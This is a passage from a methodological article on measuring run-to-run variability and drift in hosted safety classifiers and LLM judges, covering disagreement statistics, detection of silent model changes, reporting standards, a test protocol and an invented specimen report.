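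If the service flags a text with probability *p* in March and *q* in September, a March run and a September run disagree about it with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Two March runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and two September runs with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). The first probability minus the average of the other two is (*p* − *q*)², which is zero only if the flag probability is the same in both months.

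In the example, runs from different months disagree on 46 texts. If two runs from the same month disagree on 18 texts in each month, the excess is 28, as large as if 28 texts had switched completely from one label to the other. If two September runs instead disagree on 50 texts, the excess is only 12, and much of the disagreement between the months comes from the service becoming less consistent. The tester can't tell these cases apart without repeating the September run.

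Repeated runs also protect against conditions that affect a whole run at once. McNemar's test assumes that texts change label independently, but a run that reaches a different replica may shift many labels together. Here are invented counts of flagged texts for two services, each with four runs a month:

| Service | March | September | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 214, 211, 215, 212 | 192, 195, 190, 193 | Drift |
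| B | 214, 193, 210, 191 | 192, 213, 195, 211 | Servers that differ between runs |

A tester who made only the first run in each month could get the same McNemar result for both services. With four runs, the tester would see that service B varies as much within a month as between months.

For service A, every March count is higher than every September count. Eight runs can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, and only two of these put all the high counts in one group and all the low counts in the other. Without drift, the chance of such a split is 2 in 70, or 2.9 percent. With three runs at each date it would be 2 in 20, or 10 percent, so this method could never reach the 5 percent level. The calculation treats each run as one observation, which is cautious when the scores of different texts may shift together.

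Spreading each month's runs over a week or more, at different hours, makes the runs less likely to share the same conditions. It also keeps a brief fault, such as the day of wrong scores at OpenAI in 2023, from being mistaken for a lasting change.

### Watching for silent model changes

Testers can also look for changes in the underlying model without using safety texts. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues developed a cheap method for services that return only words. It uses inputs for which two possible first words are so nearly tied that the answer varies between calls, even at temperature zero. Even a small change to the model tends to break the tie, after which nearly every call returns the same word.

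To find these inputs, the team sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It then samples five of them 50 times each as a reference. In a later check, it sends each prompt only three times and compares the mix of answers with the reference.

In laboratory tests, the team altered nine open-weight models by training them further, deleting some weights or adding noise. Each method's score is the chance that it rates an altered model as more changed than an unaltered one, so guessing scores 0.5. The new method scored 0.90 at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best rival that also used only output words scored 0.88 at $67.

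The team then checked 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One came from Together redirecting the Mistral model, which the changelog confirms. Two others may have a similar explanation, but the team had no independent record to check most of its detections against.

In their earlier study of token probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 were on open-weight models, which a user might expect to be the most stable because their weights are public. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

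Neither study covered moderation endpoints. The word-based method could work for a prompted judge or a hosted guard model, because both reply in words, but it fails if the provider hides the start of the model's output, as happened with two endpoints the team tried. An alarm also would not show which safety labels had changed, if any, so the tester would still have to rescore the fixed set.

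## What a report of repeated runs should show

If researchers publish only a classifier's average score, someone who repeats the test two years later can see that the average has changed but can't tell whether the cause is drift, run-to-run variability, failed calls or a different cut-off. Standards bodies have begun to advise evaluators on what to record, but they have written mainly about tests of language models, and much less about the classifiers that grade the output.

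### Existing guidance

Much of the statistics in this area goes back to Miller's 2024 paper on error bars for language models answering test questions. His formulas also work for a classifier's labels, but they require a score for every text, so a researcher has to decide how to treat failed calls first.

In January 2026, NIST released a draft of voluntary practices for automated tests of language models and AI agents, introduced in its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), NIST treats the number of trials per test item as a tradeoff between cost and uncertainty. It names two sources of variation, the random sampling of answers and the choice of test items, and suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each item as well as averages.

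The Princeton researchers think this is too weak. They want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement and to ask for each task's variance across runs. A system that always fails the same tasks is easier to fix than one that fails different tasks each time, but both can have the same average score. The researchers' evidence comes from more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 models working as AI agents, with five runs per task. Agents take many steps, and two runs can diverge at any of them, so this evidence supports repeating agent tests more strongly than repeating every call to a classifier that returns one score.

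The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives the most detailed advice on logging in *Best Practice* (2026). It advises evaluators to run several trials per item, document how many, and report standard errors or confidence intervals. It warns that outputs vary even at temperature zero, partly because providers batch requests. Evaluators should keep separate logs for the model under test and the judge, and record the model version, the provider and all settings.

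Live classifiers fall mostly outside the scope of this advice. The network excludes tests of safeguards, which would seem to include most tests of a moderation filter, and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which would include many studies of how often chatbots give unsafe answers. The advice applies to a classifier only when it grades the answers in some other test. Even then, each repeated trial uses a new answer from the tested model, so the results mix the grader's variation with the model's. The network also asks evaluators to check a sample of the grader's verdicts against human judgments and to take particular care with graders that can give different verdicts on the same answer.

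### Two examples of partial reporting

*MÖVE*, the German public-sector benchmark, tested its judge, GPT-4o mini, separately from the models being graded. The judge scored 200 answers per task ten times each, at temperature zero with a fixed seed, and the scores still varied. For each measure, the paper reports the width of a 95 percent interval for the average score, and these widths ranged from 0.009 to 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. It gives separate intervals for sampling error, with median widths of 0.015 to 0.037 depending on the task. These figures let readers see that rescoring the same answers can move a model's score by about as much as the typical gap between neighbours in the ranking.

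The repetition interval could describe either a single run or the average of all ten runs, which would vary about a third as much. For faithfulness (whether an answer keeps to its source), the published standard deviation of repeated scores for one answer averaged 0.043. With 200 answers, that implies an interval about 0.012 wide for a single run and 0.004 wide for the ten-run average. The published interval is 0.014 wide, so it almost certainly describes a single run. With a list of the ten run averages, readers would not have needed this calculation.

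*FakeSpotter* (Spitale and Germani, 2026) describes a tool that estimates whether a text is misinformation likely to spread. A pinned version of GPT-4o mini scores each text on 19 features in three separate runs, and the tool uses the averages. Spitale and Germani report the model version, the temperature, the number of runs and the rule for unreadable replies, which is to try up to three times with a growing wait between attempts. They dropped four of their 768 texts because scoring failed.

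Spitale and Germani's count of four missing texts combines network errors, replies still unreadable after retries, and texts that scored zero on all 19 features, which they took as a sign of a silent fault. A network error usually has nothing to do with the text, but an all-zero score might be correct for a bland text. The count also covers only texts that were lost for good, so readers can't tell how many calls needed a retry. With only four texts missing, none of this could change the findings much. The same lack of detail would be a serious gap in a study that lost a fifth of its texts, as Waibl and colleagues did with gpt-oss-20b.

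Three runs also give a poor estimate of how much one text's score varies. If the scores follow a bell curve, the standard deviation from three runs falls between a sixth of the true value and nearly twice the true value 95% of the time. Spitale and Germani combine the standard deviations across features into part of a "caution index" that users see for each text. Combining them makes the result steadier, but only if the features vary independently.

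### A test protocol

The steps below are in the order in which a tester would carry them out.

1. Fix the texts, the settings and the cut-off. Save the texts in a file with every space and line break, because a changed character makes a different input. Choose the cut-off on other texts, because a tester who has already seen the runs could pick one that makes the labels look stable. The network gives similar advice about prompts and settings, which evaluators should adjust on one set of data before reporting results on another.

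2. Turn off caches in the test software and in any gateway between it and the provider. A provider's own cache is harder to rule out. If the last decimals of the scores change between repeats, the service is computing at least some of them afresh. If every score is identical and repeated texts come back much faster than new ones, a cache is a likely explanation.

3. Run on different days and at different hours, including at least one busy period and one quiet one. Put the texts in a new random order each time, so that a short outage doesn't remove the same topic from every run. Before each run, send a few texts whose usual scores are known. This would catch a fault like OpenAI's day of wrong scores in 2023. It can also catch the degraded models that the network warns about, which a provider may serve after changing its configuration.

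4. Log every call, including retries. Each entry needs the time, the text's number, the attempt number, the model name in the request, the model name in the reply, the status code, the response time and the full reply. Set the number of retries and the wait between them in advance. Keep abandoned runs in the log and label them as such.

5. Keep the raw scores without rounding them, along with the provider's own flags. A later researcher can calculate labels for any cut-off from the scores, but can't recover the scores from the labels.

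6. Repeat borderline texts more often. Once the full runs are finished, choose the texts whose average score is close to the cut-off and send each of them another 20 times or so. Leave these extra calls out of the overall rate, because they would give borderline texts too much weight.

### The minimum contents

| What to report | Mistake a reader could make without it |
|---|---|
| Dates of the runs, and the requested and returned model names | Blaming the chatbot for a change in the classifier |
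| Cut-off, settings and any caching | Comparing rates based on different rules, or counting cached copies as new tests |
| Number of runs, including discarded ones | Taking a selected run for a typical one |
| Result of each run | Missing an odd run, or a steady change during the test |
| Text-level disagreement, with a description of the texts | Assuming that a steady average means steady labels |
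| Failed calls by type, before and after retries, and how the researcher treated them | Reading outages or refusals as safe replies |
| Interval for sampling error | Expecting a small difference between chatbots to hold for new replies |
| Interval for repetition | Mistaking ordinary variation on the same texts for drift |

A report should list disagreement between runs on individual texts on its own line, because equal averages can hide different behaviour. NIST's *New Report* gives an example from two reasoning tests, one on simple tables of data and one on logical arguments. A group of language models averaged roughly 83 percent on both. On the tables test, their answers to the same question were more consistent, but there was more difference between one question and another.

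Separate intervals are useful because readers have different questions. Someone who cares only about the texts in the file needs the interval for run-to-run variation. NIST points out that the usual standard error (the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of questions) is too large for that purpose. If the researcher also reports an intraclass correlation, they should include the spread of the texts, as Zhu recommends for any reliability ratio.

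A report of repeated runs should also include a line about correctness, even if it is only "not tested". In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small open-weight models graded 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. Llama 3 8B gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3 percent of the answers. Yet its scores correlated at only 0.275 with the average of nine human raters, and averaged 23 points higher. The human raters agreed closely with one another, so disagreement among them is unlikely to explain the gap.

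Where correct labels are available, Zhu advises reporting wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately. The judge in his science experiment had an overall error rate of 4.72 percent, but it accepted 10.4 percent of the claims that were missing from an answer and rejected 0.1 percent of those that were present. For a safety classifier, the equivalent figures are the share of harmful texts it passes and the share of harmless texts it flags.

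### A specimen report

Suppose a paper contains the sentence "The classifier flagged 10.0 percent of the chatbot's replies, and the result was consistent across five runs." The table below could replace that sentence. It uses the invented set of 1,000 replies, 40 of them borderline, and adds some invented failed calls.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Texts | 1,000 replies to 1,000 different prompts, saved before the first run |
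| Classifier | Pinned version; every reply returned the same model name |
| Cut-off | 0.50, chosen on other texts |
| Caching | Off in the test software; unknown at the provider, but scores varied in the last decimals |
| Runs | Five, between March 2 and March 13, at different hours; none discarded |
| Flagged in each run | 9.7%, 10.3%, 10.1%, 9.6%, 10.3% |
| Average | 10.0% |
| Labels by text | 81 flagged in every run, 881 in none, 38 in some |
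| Two-run disagreement | 2.0% of texts, averaged over all pairs of runs |
| Failed calls | 50 of 5,046: 38 rate limits and 12 timeouts |
| First call failed | 40 of 5,000 (0.8%) |
| No label after three attempts | 4 of 5,000 (0.08%), all long replies that timed out in the fourth run; left out of that run's rate |
| Possible average, whatever the missing labels | 10.0% to 10.1% |
| 95% interval for sampling error | ±1.8 points |
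| 95% interval for repetition | ±0.3 points for the average, ±0.6 for one run |
| Correctness | Not tested |

The original sentence is accurate about the average, but a reader could easily think the labels were consistent too. In the table, 119 texts were flagged at least once, and 38 of them, almost a third, also passed at least once. Two more texts were unstable but happened to get the same label five times, about as many as one would expect, so the true number of unstable texts is 40.

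With the two intervals, later researchers can tell when a new result suggests drift and when sampling error could explain it, which they could not do from the original sentence. Suppose someone sends the same 1,000 replies to the classifier in September and it flags 10.9 percent. Run-to-run variation alone would rarely move the result more than about 0.7 percentage points from the old average, so they would have reason to look for drift. If the chatbot instead writes 1,000 new replies and the classifier flags 10.9 percent, sampling error could easily explain the difference.

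The table fits on one page, and the researcher can publish the log separately. If the texts are too dangerous to release, others can still check the failed calls and the disagreement between runs using a file of text IDs, scores and times.

### Repeating only part of the set

One objection to repeated runs is their cost. In the example, five runs barely improve the average, and the same 5,000 calls would be better used on new replies. The network advises evaluators to weigh the number of trials against their budget, but it doesn't say which practices a poorly funded team should put first.

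The objection is right about precision, but repeats also show how unstable the labels are, and a researcher can measure that on part of the set. Suppose that in a first run of all 1,000 texts, 100 score within 0.10 of the cut-off, including all 40 borderline ones. The researcher sends those 100 texts four more times and a random 300 of the other 900 once more, on different days. This takes 1,700 calls in total, compared with 5,000 for five full runs.

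About 20 of the 100 texts near the cut-off will change label between any two runs. If none of the 300 others changes, the estimate for the whole set is 20 texts in 1,000, or 2 percent, the same as from five full runs. This estimate is less certain, because up to about 1 percent of the other 900 texts could still differ between two runs, which would raise the total to nearly 3 percent. The overall rate has the same standard error as with five full runs, 0.91 points, because all the run-to-run noise comes from the 40 borderline texts and the researcher averages five labels for each of them.

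The saving depends on finding the unstable texts from their scores. A band of 0.10 on either side is generous if a text's scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.02, as in the earlier example. But the band may miss many unstable texts when a prompted judge reasons in writing, because the judge's scores can jump much further, so the random group should then be larger.

If the service returns only labels, the researcher has to choose the subset at random. A random 200 of the 1,000 texts would contain about eight borderline ones, but could easily contain three or 13, so the estimated disagreement could range from 0.8 to 3.3 percent. The repetition interval from a subset also has to be narrowed to describe the full set, because noise averages out over more texts. An interval of ±1.4 points for one run of 200 texts corresponds to ±0.6 points for one run of 1,000.

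### Different needs for filters and averages

The operator of a chat filter can use the same log as a researcher but needs different figures from it. In the specimen, three attempts reduced the share of texts without a label from 0.8 to 0.08 percent. A chat product that has time for only one call can't retry, so with a million messages a day it would have about 8,000 unchecked or blocked messages instead of 800. The operator also needs the number of failures in each hour, because all four lost texts were in the fourth run and a two-week average would hide such a cluster.

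Response time also matters more to the operator, especially under load. Waibl and colleagues timed the systems they tested under controlled conditions, using a single fixed machine to send requests to the online services. This gives a fair comparison between systems, but an application that sends hundreds of messages at once may wait longer.

The operator should measure text-level disagreement on a sample of the product's own messages, because a forum about drug use or self-harm could have many more borderline texts than the specimen. If the product makes one call per message, the relevant figure is how often single calls disagree.

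For a published average, anything that shifts the whole result is the greater danger. When comparing two chatbots, it is safest to mix their saved replies in random order within each run, so that an update or an outage affects both.

Some research also needs the operator's figures, because each label matters individually when a researcher reads only the flagged replies or trains another model on the labels.
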